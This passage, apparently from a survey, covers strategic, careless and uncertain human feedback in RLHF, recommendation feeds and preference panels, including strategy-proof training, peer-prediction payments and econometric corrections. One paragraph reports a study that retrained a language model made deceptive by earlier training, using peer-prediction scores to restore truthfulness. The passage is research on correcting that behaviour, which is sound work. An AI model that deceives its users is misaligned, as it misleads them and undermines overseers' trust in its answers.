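*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) aims to recover the average utility of each response across such mixed populations, and shows that standard training gives too little weight to people with firm preferences. Suppose 70% of users value a response 1 point above the alternative, while 30% value it 10 points below. On average, users value it 2.3 points below the alternative (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3). But the first group picks it 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so it wins about 51% of comparisons and standard training gives it the higher reward. If the second group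 valued it 100 points below instead of 10, its share of wins would hardly change, because these users already reject it almost every time.

The sign estimator replaces the usual training objective with one that counts how often the reward model predicts the wrong winner. It uses only which response most people prefer, not the size of the majority. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct order of average utilities if tastes are distributed symmetrically around the average. Standard training can get the order wrong even then, because the size of each majority depends on how much people disagree as well as on the average difference in utility between the two responses.

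Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated users modelled on real people, without requiring their tastes to be symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which they disagreed fell from 12% to 8%. But the estimator would not help in the example with the 70% and 30% groups, where tastes are far from symmetric, because the response still wins 51% of comparisons and would still be ranked first. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Gölz and colleagues that no method can recover average utility from such comparisons in general.

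## Do people who give feedback have a reason to report truthfully?

The methods in the previous section assume that labellers pick the answer they prefer, apart from some noise. Whether they have a reason to do so depends on how the result affects them. A contractor usually has no stake in it, but when a listener presses "like" on a music service, it soon affects what she hears. Someone on a panel that shapes a model for the whole public may want to pull the model towards her own views.

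What counts as a truthful answer also depends on the labeller's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labellers who extend the developer's judgement, those who supply independent evidence, and those who have authority to decide on behalf of the public. A contractor in the first role is doing her job when she follows the developer's guidelines against her own taste, but a member of a public panel who did the same would fail to represent the public.

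### Paid labellers

A paid labeller has little reason to lie, but she can save effort by not reading the answers. Futurism reported on internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc, about a programme the data company Scale AI ran to help train Google's AI. According to the documents, contractors submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, and in many cases still got paid. The documents cover written work, not how often contractors click at random when comparing answers, but contractors can save effort that way too.

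*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that on each comparison a labeller either reads both answers or picks one at random. Studies it cites estimate that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets, though carelessness is hard to separate from honest disagreement. The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons, but this works poorly when careful people disagree. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer the first answer in a typical pair. A careful labeller and an expert from the same population then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a labeller who clicks at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. The company would need to check about 150 comparisons before this gap reached twice its standard error.

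Liu, Wang and colleagues propose comparing each labeller's answers with their own earlier ones instead. If the company repeats a comparison, someone with stable preferences will give the same answer, and someone who clicks at random will do so only half the time. A random clicker would match on all of five repeats about 3% of the time, so a few repeats will catch most of them. But a labeller who always picks the longer response without reading either would also pass.

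The company could then use its checks to give a bonus to everyone who scores above some threshold, or to raise pay in proportion to the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both with an ideal case in which the company sees exactly how careful each labeller is. With n checks per labeller, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) under a threshold bonus. Four times as many checks therefore cut the loss to a quarter under proportional pay and to a little under half under a threshold bonus. No other contract makes the loss shrink faster than proportional pay does. The result depends on labellers being able to choose any degree of care. Frick and colleagues showed in 2023 that threshold bonuses do better when workers can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort.

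Better pay cannot elicit a true preference from a labeller who has none. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, often differently when asked again. In two datasets of human feedback, they removed the labellers whose answers were least consistent. This changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of labellers would reverse some close verdicts, but the inconsistent answers also leaned in one direction, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not average out the bias.

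### Users as unpaid labellers

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to her question and asks which is better. She knows what she wanted to find out, which a contractor can only guess, but she doesn't have to read both answers. The company can't easily test her, because she writes her own questions and hasn't agreed to answer anything twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model's answer, and η the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. She then picks the stronger model's answer with probability

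1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks it 70% of the time, a user with η = 0.5 picks it 60% of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. In their experiments, Cai and Li used these differences to filter out careless users, which improved the models they trained on the remaining data.

The user's choices alone do not determine η. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or might have η = 0.2 with μ at 1. Cai and Li recommend estimating μ separately by having experts label a few tens of comparisons, but this gives only a rough answer. With 30 expert labels, an estimate of 0.7 for μ has a standard error of about 0.08. Moving μ by that much in either direction puts that user's η between 0.36 and 0.83. The company could still rank users by attentiveness, because the ranking is the same for any μ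 above one half.

Even the ranking depends on all attentive users preferring the stronger model equally often. A user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's plain style will look inattentive, and the filter will remove her honest answers. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or accounting for their prompts, which helps only if the groups reflect such differences in taste.

### Users who train their own recommendations

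A user of a personalised service has a stake in her feedback because it affects what she sees or hears next. Suppose a listener gets 2 points of enjoyment from playing a silly pop song to the end and 1 point from skipping to something else. She expects her next ten songs to be similar and worth 1 point each if she plays it through, or a mix worth 1.5 points each if she skips it. Playing the song gives her 12 points and skipping it gives her 16, so she skips a song she likes. Treating the skip as dislike would be the same mistake as assuming that an applicant dislikes every school she left off her list.

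In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's taste in music. Everyone first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their preferences. The descriptions did not affect which songs the player chose, so differences between the groups could not come from the music.

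Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Some may have been trying to please the experimenters. But the promise of personal recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, and after a closer analysis Cen and colleagues concluded that the wish to please was not the main cause.

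Like the jump at the priority boundary in Cambridge, the 1.9 ratio shows that people respond to the rules, but it does not measure how many give false answers. A listener who presses "like" more often, but only for songs she likes, gives the service better information. The survey that followed is more direct evidence of misleading feedback. Nearly half the participants said they behaved strategically on the services they normally use. Some ignored content they liked so that the service would not recommend too much of it, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

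These listeners want the service to learn their tastes, but they hide some preferences because they expect it to draw too broad a conclusion from one action. A chatbot that adapts to each user could create the same problem. For example, someone might hesitate to approve a funny answer because she doesn't want jokes in every reply. The experiment tested only music, so it does not show how common this is among chatbot users.

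### Panels that shape a shared model

When several people shape one model, each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three panel members decide how cautious a model should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and their ideals are 3, 4 and 8. The developer uses the mean of their reports, which is 5 if all three are truthful. The third member wants more caution, so he reports 10 and raises the mean to 5.67. If the other two respond by reporting 1, the mean falls to 4, and nobody can then gain by changing a report. Anyone who took the reports 1, 1 and 10 literally would misjudge what all three want.

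The median of the true ideals is 4, and it stays at 4 if the third member reports 10. He can change it only by reporting a number below 4, which would move it further from his ideal. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategy-proof whenever each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. The disadvantage is that the median doesn't reflect how far the other members' ideals are from the result. It would be 4 whether the third member's ideal was 5 or 10.

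*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) tested these incentives in a laboratory with groups of five. One rule took the mean of the reports, another dropped the highest and lowest before taking the mean, and a third took the median. In theory, the second rule should not discourage exaggeration, because three reports still count and each person can try to pull their average, but many organisations use it in the belief that it does. Subjects misreported to broadly the same extent under both means, though those with extreme ideals exaggerated slightly less when the rule dropped outliers. Subjects were more sincere under the median.

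The median is harder to use when a decision has several connected parts. Suppose three people divide a budget of 100 among three projects and propose (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50). The median for each project is 50, so the medians add up to 150. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, studied a rule that scales the medians to fit the budget, but scaling again gives voters a reason to misreport. In one of their examples, a voter whose ideal is (20, 20, 60) gets (12.5, 12.5, 75) if everyone is sincere, but can get exactly her ideal by proposing (35, 35, 30).

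In their experiment, no subject found this kind of manipulation. Subjects voted truthfully more often under the scaled median than under the mean, and their total welfare was higher. But many votes under the scaled median were still insincere, even where truth-telling was a best reply. Under the mean, subjects cast extreme votes mainly when they could easily see which extreme would help them. People may therefore exaggerate less in a complicated training process than in a simple vote, but this would be because they couldn't see how exaggerating would help them, and the effect could disappear once someone explained it.

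### A definition of strategy-proof learning

When panel members compare responses instead of reporting a number on a scale, a developer has to infer their ideals from many choices. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) define strategy-proofness for this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length or politeness. A truthful labeller answers each comparison according to the logit formula with her true weights, and a strategic one answers as if she had different weights. A training method is strategy-proof if no labeller can increase the final model's expected value to her by using false weights, whatever the others report.

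Methods that estimate each labeller's reward and then maximise the total can give labellers a reason to misreport. Suppose response a contains half a unit of each of two features, while response b contains three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. Labeller 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, so that the method chooses b, which she prefers, instead of a.

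| Response | Value to labeller 1 | Value to labeller 2 | True total | Total after labeller 1's false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The method would choose a if both labellers reported truthfully, but labeller 1's false report makes it choose b and raises her reward from 0.50 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie also benefits her under a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

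One strategic labeller can do a lot of damage. Suppose nine labellers value response a at 1 point each and b at nothing, while a tenth values a at nothing and b at 0.01 points. Response b also has an unusual layout that nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller pretends to value the layout at 10 points, b beats a by 10.01 points to 9. He gains 0.01 points and the others lose 9 between them. A cap on the strength of reported preferences would prevent this only if the other labellers' real preferences were reasonably close to the cap. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this kind of misreporting can eliminate almost all the achievable welfare, even with unlimited data.

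### The cost of ruling out manipulation

A developer can remove the incentive to misreport by using a strategy-proof method, but this can reduce total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with k labellers sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare.

The proof turns an election into a training problem in which each candidate is a response, and each labeller values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategy-proof training method would then also be a strategy-proof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only such rule that can elect three or more different candidates is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite. Suppose there are ten labellers, and the other nine all rank the dictator's second choice first and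 the dictator's favourite third or lower. The second choice would be worth almost 10 points in total, but the method would pick the dictator's favourite, worth about 1.

Choosing the dictator by lottery does not improve the worst case. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 point to them, but share a second choice worth almost 1 point to each. All other responses are worth about 0. Whoever wins the lottery, the model gives a response worth about 1 point in total, although the shared second choice would be worth almost 10. The theorem does not apply to Deferred Acceptance because each pupil cares only about her own school place, whereas all the labellers have to share one model.

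### Taking the median of learned rewards

To avoid the 1/k bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and extend the median to learned rewards. Their method, the pessimistic median, estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labellers, for every combination of weights within the margins, and chooses the model with the highest worst-case welfare over these medians.

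If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, truth-telling would always be a best strategy. Because the developer has to estimate them, a labeller may gain a little from misreporting, since an error can change the sign of a median weight that is close to zero. Apart from logarithmic terms, her gain is at most proportional to

κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons from each labeller, and κ is larger when her comparisons provide poor evidence about some of the models that training could produce. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit.

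The loss of welfare compared with the best possible model is at most of the order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term again depends on how well the comparisons cover the best model. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. If a developer doubles the number of labellers, each has to provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, so the total number rises eightfold.

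These guarantees require that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. A developer could then set each feature according to the sign of its median weight, and a labeller would have no reason to misreport one weight to influence another feature. If more detail always makes an answer longer, the features are connected like the projects in Puppe and Rollmann's budget, and the argument fails. The developer must also know which features matter, because the guarantees do not cover preferences that the features miss.

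The first term in the welfare bound also depends on how tastes vary. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the average as more labellers join, which happens if tastes are spread symmetrically but not in general. In the earlier example, 70% of users slightly prefer one response and 30% strongly prefer the alternative. The median rule favours the majority's response even when many users take part, although that response lowers average welfare.

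### Is ordinary training open to manipulation?

Standard training pools everyone's comparisons instead of estimating a reward for each labeller. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result from Siththaranjan and colleagues that labellers can gain by misreporting. When all pairs are equally common in the data, standard training ranks responses by how often they win, which is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. Suppose three labellers prefer a to b to c, two prefer b to a to c, and everyone compares every pair. Response a wins 8 comparisons, b wins 7 and c wins none. If the two who like b best falsely pick c over a, a wins only 6 and b comes first with 7.

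*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which labellers gain nothing from such lies. It proves that a model trained on pooled comparisons can give each person the same expected welfare as a model that answers every question by drawing a labeller at random and following her choice. Under that lottery, a labeller's answer matters only when she is drawn, so she should pick what she prefers. In the example, the two labellers who falsely picked c over a would make the model more likely to give c when it had to choose between a and c.

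The results differ because they make different assumptions about how the model uses the scores. The lie in the Borda example works if the model always gives the highest-scoring response. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume that the model chooses between two responses using the logit fit's probabilities, so a response that wins narrowly appears only slightly more often than the other. The weaker the penalty for moving away from the original model, the more training concentrates the model's choices on the top response, and the less the lottery result protects against lying.

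The comparisons used for training must also match the choices the model will face, and labellers must always pick the answer they prefer. With logit noise, someone who slightly prefers an answer might pick it only 60% of the time. She could then increase her influence by picking it every time, which would exaggerate how strongly she prefers it.

A random-labeller rule can also lose almost all the possible welfare when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in four datasets of real choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In each dataset, the strategy-proof rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. The 1/k bound may therefore be much too pessimistic for typical disagreements, though the comparison relies on using people's fitted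 preferences to measure how strongly each person cares.

All these theorems concern what labellers could gain by misreporting, not whether they try to. The experiments with panels and music listeners are evidence that people adapt their reports when they understand the rules and care about the result. A language model's labellers would find it much harder to work out how one answer affects the final product.

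### Paying for answers that predict other people's

If a labeller has no stake in the model, a developer can create one with payments. Nobody can check a preference against a correct answer, so peer prediction pays people based on how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays two labellers whenever they agree, but this can reward them for hiding unusual judgements. Suppose most answers are safe and a labeller spots one that seems harmful. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the other labeller will notice the problem, she can expect to earn more by calling the answer safe.

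Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for comparisons that avoids this problem. Suppose Ann compares responses a and b. The developer also asks Ben to compare c with b, and Cara to compare c with a. If Ann says a is better, she gains 1 if Ben prefers c to b and loses 1 if he doesn't. She also loses 1 if Cara prefers c to a and gains 1 if Cara doesn't. If Ann says b is better, the gains and losses are swapped.

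To see why this rewards honesty, suppose that everyone would agree on the order of the three responses, and that all orders seemed equally likely to Ann before she read a and b. Once she sees that a is better than b, three orders remain, with c first, in the middle or last. c beats b in two of them but beats a in only one. If Ann is truthful, she therefore expects to gain 1/3 from Ben's answer and 1/3 from Cara's, or 2/3 in total. If she lies, she expects to lose 2/3, and if she answers without reading, her expected gain is zero.

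Chen, Feng and Yu prove that truth-telling is an equilibrium for a broad class of noisy preferences, including the Bradley–Terry model. This equilibrium pays at least as much as any other in which everyone follows the same strategy, but everyone could earn just as much by always giving the opposite of their true answer. No payment rule can avoid this tie without further information about the true answers. The guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness, because each person should be truthful only if they expect the others to be truthful too.

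It also requires labellers to share the same expectations about the responses before they read them. Suppose Ann likes concise answers but knows that most people prefer detailed ones. Response a is concise, b is detailed and c is in between. She might expect Ben to prefer c to b 40% of the time and Cara to prefer c to a 60% of the time. Her expected payment would then be −0.4 if she truthfully chose a and 0.4 if she chose b. The payment can encourage labellers to read carefully when they broadly agree about quality, but it can discourage people from reporting a taste they know is unusual.

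The way a company converts scores into money matters as well. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that most peer prediction methods only ensure that truthful reporting gives the highest average score. Truthful reporting may not earn the most money if the company pays a bonus only above a threshold. For example, one method scores a matching answer as 1 divided by the share of labels that give that answer, and a mismatch as 0. Suppose 10% of labels are "harmful", and two truthful labellers both say "harmful" about the same item 5% of the time. A match on "harmful" then scores 10, and a match on "safe" scores about 1.1. On a single item, a truthful labeller scores about 1.4 on average, while someone who always says "harmful" scores 1. But the person who always says "harmful" has a 10% chance of scoring 10, compared with 5% for the truthful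 labeller, and so would do better if only top scores earned a bonus.

Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which truth-telling gives the best chance of reaching the threshold, wherever it is set. One solution is to turn each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, but the extra randomness makes careful work harder to distinguish from careless work. Their alternative for questions with two possible answers sets in advance how often each answer should appear in a labeller's record. If she gives one answer too often, the rule changes some of her answers at random before scoring them, so she gains nothing by repeating the more common answer. The guarantee applies to batches of similar questions, but not to questions with more than two answers. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for whole rankings, scoring them by how many pairs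 two people put in the same order. In tests on simulated rankings and real preferences for sushi, the scores still distinguished good reports from poor ones.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) also apply peer prediction to AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, they score a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. They used such scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. They also prove that truth-telling remains approximately an equilibrium when participants start with different expectations, provided there are enough of them and they come from the same varied population.

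This success does not carry over directly to human labellers, because training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score, while people may care about other things. The theorems for human labellers assume that they want only to maximise their payments. A panel member who cares how a public model treats her community may give up a few dollars to influence it, and the developer would have to pay her more than that influence is worth to get her to report truthfully.

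## When can the corrections for rankings be applied to human feedback?

A listener who holds back a "like" and a panel member who exaggerates both misstate their preferences, as does an applicant who leaves her favourite school off her list. Econometricians can often correct for the applicant's omission, but each correction relies on something that admissions systems happen to provide, such as published rules or a separate place for every pupil. Researchers have hardly tested these corrections on human feedback to AI systems. Except for results credited to a named study of feedback, the conclusions below are therefore inferences from the conditions in the econometric papers.

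### A rating as a choice between models

Agarwal and Somaini treat a ranked list as a choice among lotteries over schools. A rating can likewise be a choice among lotteries over models. Let m be a model that training might produce, u_i(m) its value to labeller i, and P_i(m | r) the probability that she attaches to getting m if she gives report r. She gives the report that maximises

Σ_m P_i(m | r) u_i(m),

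so for every other report r′ she could have given, the analyst can infer that

Σ_m [P_i(m | r) − P_i(m | r′)] u_i(m) ≥ 0.

This is the inequality for school lists, with models in place of schools. Cen and colleagues describe users of recommendation services in a similar way. Their strategic user chooses how to respond to content to maximise her total enjoyment over T recommendations, given what she believes about the algorithm. Their naive user considers only the current item (T = 1).

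Suppose that 6 of a listener's next 10 songs will be similar to the current one if she presses "like", and 2 will be if she does not. She wants the number of similar songs to be as close as possible to her ideal, and she does not press. Her ideal must therefore be below 4, the midpoint between 2 and 6. The analyst cannot conclude that she dislikes the song, because she may love it and want 3 of the next 10 to be similar.

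Now the service changes the rule so that pressing gives 3 similar songs and not pressing still gives 2. This time she presses, so her ideal is above 2.5. Together, the two choices put it between 2.5 and 4. To find out whether she wants any such songs at all, the service needs a rule with a lower midpoint, such as a "dislike" button that cuts the number from 2 to 0. If she doesn't press it, her ideal is above 1.

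With many listeners, the service can assign the rules at random. If 70% press when pressing gives 3 songs and 45% press when it gives 6, then 25% of listeners have an ideal between 2.5 and 4. Agarwal and Somaini reason the same way about changes in admissions rules. Those changes are rare, but an online service can change its rule every day.

### What the lottery correction needs

The analyst has to know what the listener believes about the button. Suppose her ideal is 5, and she wrongly thinks that pressing will give her 9 similar songs. She does not press, because 2 is closer to 5 than 9 is. An analyst who assumes the listener knows the real rule will wrongly conclude that her ideal is below 4. Families in New Haven made large errors of this kind even though the admissions rule was published, and users of AI systems usually have no published rule to consult. A service could survey its users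 about their beliefs or print each button's effect next to it. In Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment, a short description of the algorithm changed how people used the buttons, though this does not show that they would believe an exact number.

The analyst also needs to know how each report changes the outcome. In Cambridge, one set of simulated cutoffs was enough to work this out for every possible list. Doing the same for a language model directly would mean retraining it for each alternative report. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a possible shortcut, which assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. They summarise the model's behaviour in a single list of numbers, called its impact, which shows how its choices differ on each feature from choices made at random. Multiplying each of a person's weights by the matching number and adding the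 results gives her welfare, just as multiplying each school's utility by the chance of admission and adding the results gives an applicant's expected utility.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to work out what follows from known preferences, not to recover unknown ones. They warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the features miss something people care about, or if training changes how the model represents those features.

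Finally, the person needs a stake in the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the impact of a model trained on pooled comparisons is the average of the impacts each labeller's reports would produce alone, weighted by how many comparisons each supplied. Suppose a model trained only on a labeller's honest answers would be worth 500 points more to her than one trained only on random clicks. If she supplies one of 100,000 comparisons, answering honestly gains her 0.005 points. The effort of reading the responses probably outweighs that gain. If so, her answers depend on effort and habit, and we can infer almost nothing from the inequality about which model she would prefer.

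A personalised feed gives its user a much larger stake, but her ratings may also affect other people, because many services use some people's ratings to predict what others will like. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a service that keeps only the main patterns in everyone's ratings, and so can lose a minority's tastes even when all users rate honestly. Users who care about this can gain by coordinating to interact with content in ways that don't match their own tastes. For example, someone might press "like" to help a little-known musician find an audience, even though she doesn't want to hear more of the musician's songs herself. Unless the analyst includes other people's feeds in u_i, the corrected estimate will wrongly treat her "like" as evidence of her own taste.

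### A correction from pricing

Studies that use a full model of this kind to recover preferences from strategic feedback to AI systems are hard to find. The closest example is a pricing method by Liu and co-authors that Rawat describes. The seller bases each price on what the customer reveals about herself, so customers have a reason to appear less willing to pay than they are. Liu and co-authors prove that a seller that takes this information at face value loses money at a steady rate, however many customers it serves.

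Their seller alternates between two phases. In the first, it sets prices at random, so buyers gain nothing by disguising themselves and the seller observes their true characteristics. In the second, it sets personal prices again, with a markup to offset the disguise it expects. To calculate the markup, the seller must know how much it costs buyers to disguise themselves. If it doesn't, it can estimate the cost by following repeat buyers from one phase to the other. With the correction, total losses grow only with the square root of the number of customers, so four times as many customers double the loss instead of quadrupling it.

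A music service could try something similar by announcing that ratings will not affect recommendations for a week, then comparing each user's ratings in that week with her usual ones. But a listener whose ratings change nothing has no reason to rate carefully, although she also has no reason to mislead the service, whereas a buyer who faces a random price still decides whether to spend her own money. Randomly changing how strongly a "like" counts would be more informative, because the listener's ratings would still affect what she hears.

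### What a user keeps

The stability method infers preferences from the school each applicant attends and the schools she could have entered, without using the ranking she reports. It could apply to feedback where each person receives her own outcome and the options available to her are recorded.

Suppose a writing assistant offers a user three drafts of an email, a, b and c. She gives c a thumbs-up because she wants more drafts in its informal style, but she sends b. Taken literally, the thumbs-up suggests that she likes c best, whereas sending b suggests that she prefers it to the other two for this email. The analyst can model her choice of which draft to send with the same logit formula as for a pupil's feasible set, with the three drafts as the options.

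The three drafts may not be her only options, since she could also have asked for another draft or written her own. If those options take effort, her choice of b does not show that she likes it better than anything else she could have had, because it may only have been good enough to send.

The method also requires that she choose the draft for its own sake. Sending the wrong email to a client could harm her badly, so she is unlikely to do it just to train the assistant. Watching a video is different, because a click both plays the video and influences later recommendations. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a strategic user avoids comedy videos that she enjoys but that are unlike most of what she wants. An analyst who relied on what she watched would conclude that she dislikes them. Her strategy makes both her and the platform better off, and a platform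 that corrected for it by sending her more comedy would undo what she was trying to achieve. As in the song example, the platform needs to learn how much comedy she wants, not just whether she enjoys one video.

Personalisation can also violate the condition that people's options be unrelated to their unobserved tastes, because recommendation services choose options they expect the user to like. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows that this can make choice models' estimates badly wrong even when every user picks what she likes best.

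Suppose half of a service's users are jazz fans, who choose a jazz album over a pop album 90% of the time, while the other half do so 20% of the time. If everyone faced this choice, jazz would win 55% of the time. But the service offers the pair to 80% of the jazz fans and only 20% of the others, so jazz wins 76% of the recorded choices. The paper's remedy is to reweight the data. If the analyst counts each jazz fan's choice 1.25 times (1/0.8) and each other user's choice 5 times (1/0.2), jazz's share returns to 55%.

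For this to work, the analyst needs the information the service used to select the options. The service may have it, but outside researchers usually will not. If the service never offered the pair to people outside the jazz group, no weights could recover their tastes. The stability method has the same problem with pupils whose scores never give them access to a selective school.

The method fails completely when everyone receives one shared model. Each labeller then has only one possible outcome, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever she prefers. Some people may switch to a competitor's model, but this shows which whole product they prefer at given prices, and is little evidence of their preferences between the individual responses that a developer wants to compare.

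### Which comparisons would nobody reverse?

Some of a person's reports may be usable even if the analyst cannot model that person's strategy. For example, when Deferred Acceptance is used with a limit on how many schools a pupil can list, her list still shows her true order for the schools on it, because she gains nothing by misordering them.

This guarantee is harder to provide for AI training, and a result from Wojtowicz and colleagues helps explain why. They show that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each person gets her favourite option from a menu that her own report cannot change. Deferred Acceptance can give pupils different schools, each from a separate menu, but a shared model has to be the favourite on everybody's menu at once.

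Most training procedures do not meet this condition, but some still give labellers no reason to reverse a comparison. In the pooled-training result, a labeller's welfare depends on a sum over all questions. For each question, the sum contains

(share of answers that favour the first response − 1/2) × (her value for the first response − her value for the second).

If she prefers the first response, raising its share can only help her. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that she always gains by exaggerating how consistently she prefers it. Their formula also implies, though they do not put it this way, that she never gains by reversing her answer. An analyst could therefore trust which response she favours and ignore how consistently.

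The conditions of the pooled-training result still apply, including the requirement that the training questions match those the model will face. Suppose a panel member values a long answer at 2 points and a formal tone at 1 point. If she compares a long, informal answer with a short, formal one, she should pick the long one. But if she knows that the finished product will give only short answers, her choice cannot affect their length, so she gains by picking the short, formal answer to make the model more formal. The analyst will then wrongly infer that she cares more about tone than length.

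If the analyst cannot rule out such reversals, the reports place no bounds on true preferences. Even if 80% of a panel picks a over b, the share who really prefer a could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

A developer can restore the guarantee by changing the rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a mechanism is strategy-proof if it settles each question by a separate vote in which more support for a response never makes it less likely to win. The panel member's vote on length would then not affect tone. But such votes ignore how strongly people feel. One such rule in effect follows a randomly chosen person on each question. In the paper's four datasets, this rule lost less welfare where majorities were larger.

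### Indifference calls for a different correction

A labeller with no stake has no reason to reverse her answer. If she sometimes clicks at random, the majority shrinks but the same response stays ahead. Suppose 62% of answers favour response a, and labellers read carefully 60% of the time. Among careful answers, the share is

1/2 + (0.62 − 1/2) / 0.6 = 70%.

If the true rate of careful reading could be anywhere between 50% and 80%, the corrected share lies between 74% (at 50%) and 65% (at 80%), so it is a majority throughout that range.

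This reasoning assumes that careless labellers click at random. A labeller who always picks the longer response doesn't mean to mislead anyone, but she can still reverse a majority. People without a personal stake may also try to influence a system on principle. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Treiman and colleagues in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system norms they considered desirable.

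Correcting for strategy can introduce a new error when people did not act strategically. Suppose a naive listener presses "like" on every song she enjoys, although she wants to hear only one more song of the same kind. If pressing gives 3 similar songs and not pressing gives 2, the lottery correction will put her ideal number above 2.5, when it is 1.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) studies a related mistake, in which a robot misjudges whether a person is just pursuing her goal (literal) or acting to teach the robot what the goal is (pedagogic). It proves that the robot does worse when it treats a literal person as pedagogic than when it treats a pedagogic person as literal. The proof assumes that the person and the robot have the same goal, so it does not cover panel members who compete for influence. Still, it suggests that analysts should look for evidence of strategy before correcting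 for it.

### Three kinds of feedback compared

The table applies these conditions to three common ways of collecting feedback.

| | Paid labellers | Personalised feeds | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a report changes | A shared model the labeller may never use | Mainly the user's own recommendations | A shared model that members care about |
| Likely distortion | Too little care | Ratings chosen to steer recommendations | Exaggeration and sometimes reversal |
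| Lottery correction | Unsuitable, because the labeller has almost no stake | Possible if the service knows users' beliefs and varies the rule | Possible in a small panel with a simple, known rule |
| Assignment-based correction | Unsuitable | Possible for items that users choose for their own sake from a recorded set | Unsuitable |
| Bounds from the direction of comparisons | Useful if errors are random and labellers are careful at least some of the time | Only if the rule gives no reason to reverse an answer | Useful if members vote on each question separately |

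A small panel can meet the conditions for the lottery correction because its members can see how their reports affect the result. In the earlier example, the mean of three members' reports set a model's caution, and the members ended up reporting 1, 1 and 10, with a mean of 4. An analyst who knows the rule and assumes that each member responded as well as possible to the others can infer that the third member's ideal is at least 4, because otherwise he would have reported a lower number. The analyst can likewise infer that the other two members' ideals are at most 4. Both inferences are correct, since the true ideals were 3, 4 and 8, but the analyst cannot tell how far above 4 the third member's ideal lies.

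Some feedback does not fit into one column. Chatbot users who compare two answers may help train a shared model, as paid labellers do, but Cai and Li note that they have no contracts or test questions to keep them careful. One person may also have several roles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends that developers divide annotation into separate dimensions and treat each according to the labeller's role in it. For example, a panel member might apply the developer's standards when judging grammar and speak for the public when judging political balance. An analyst would then have reason to suspect strategic answers about political balance but not about grammar.

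### When people have no settled preference

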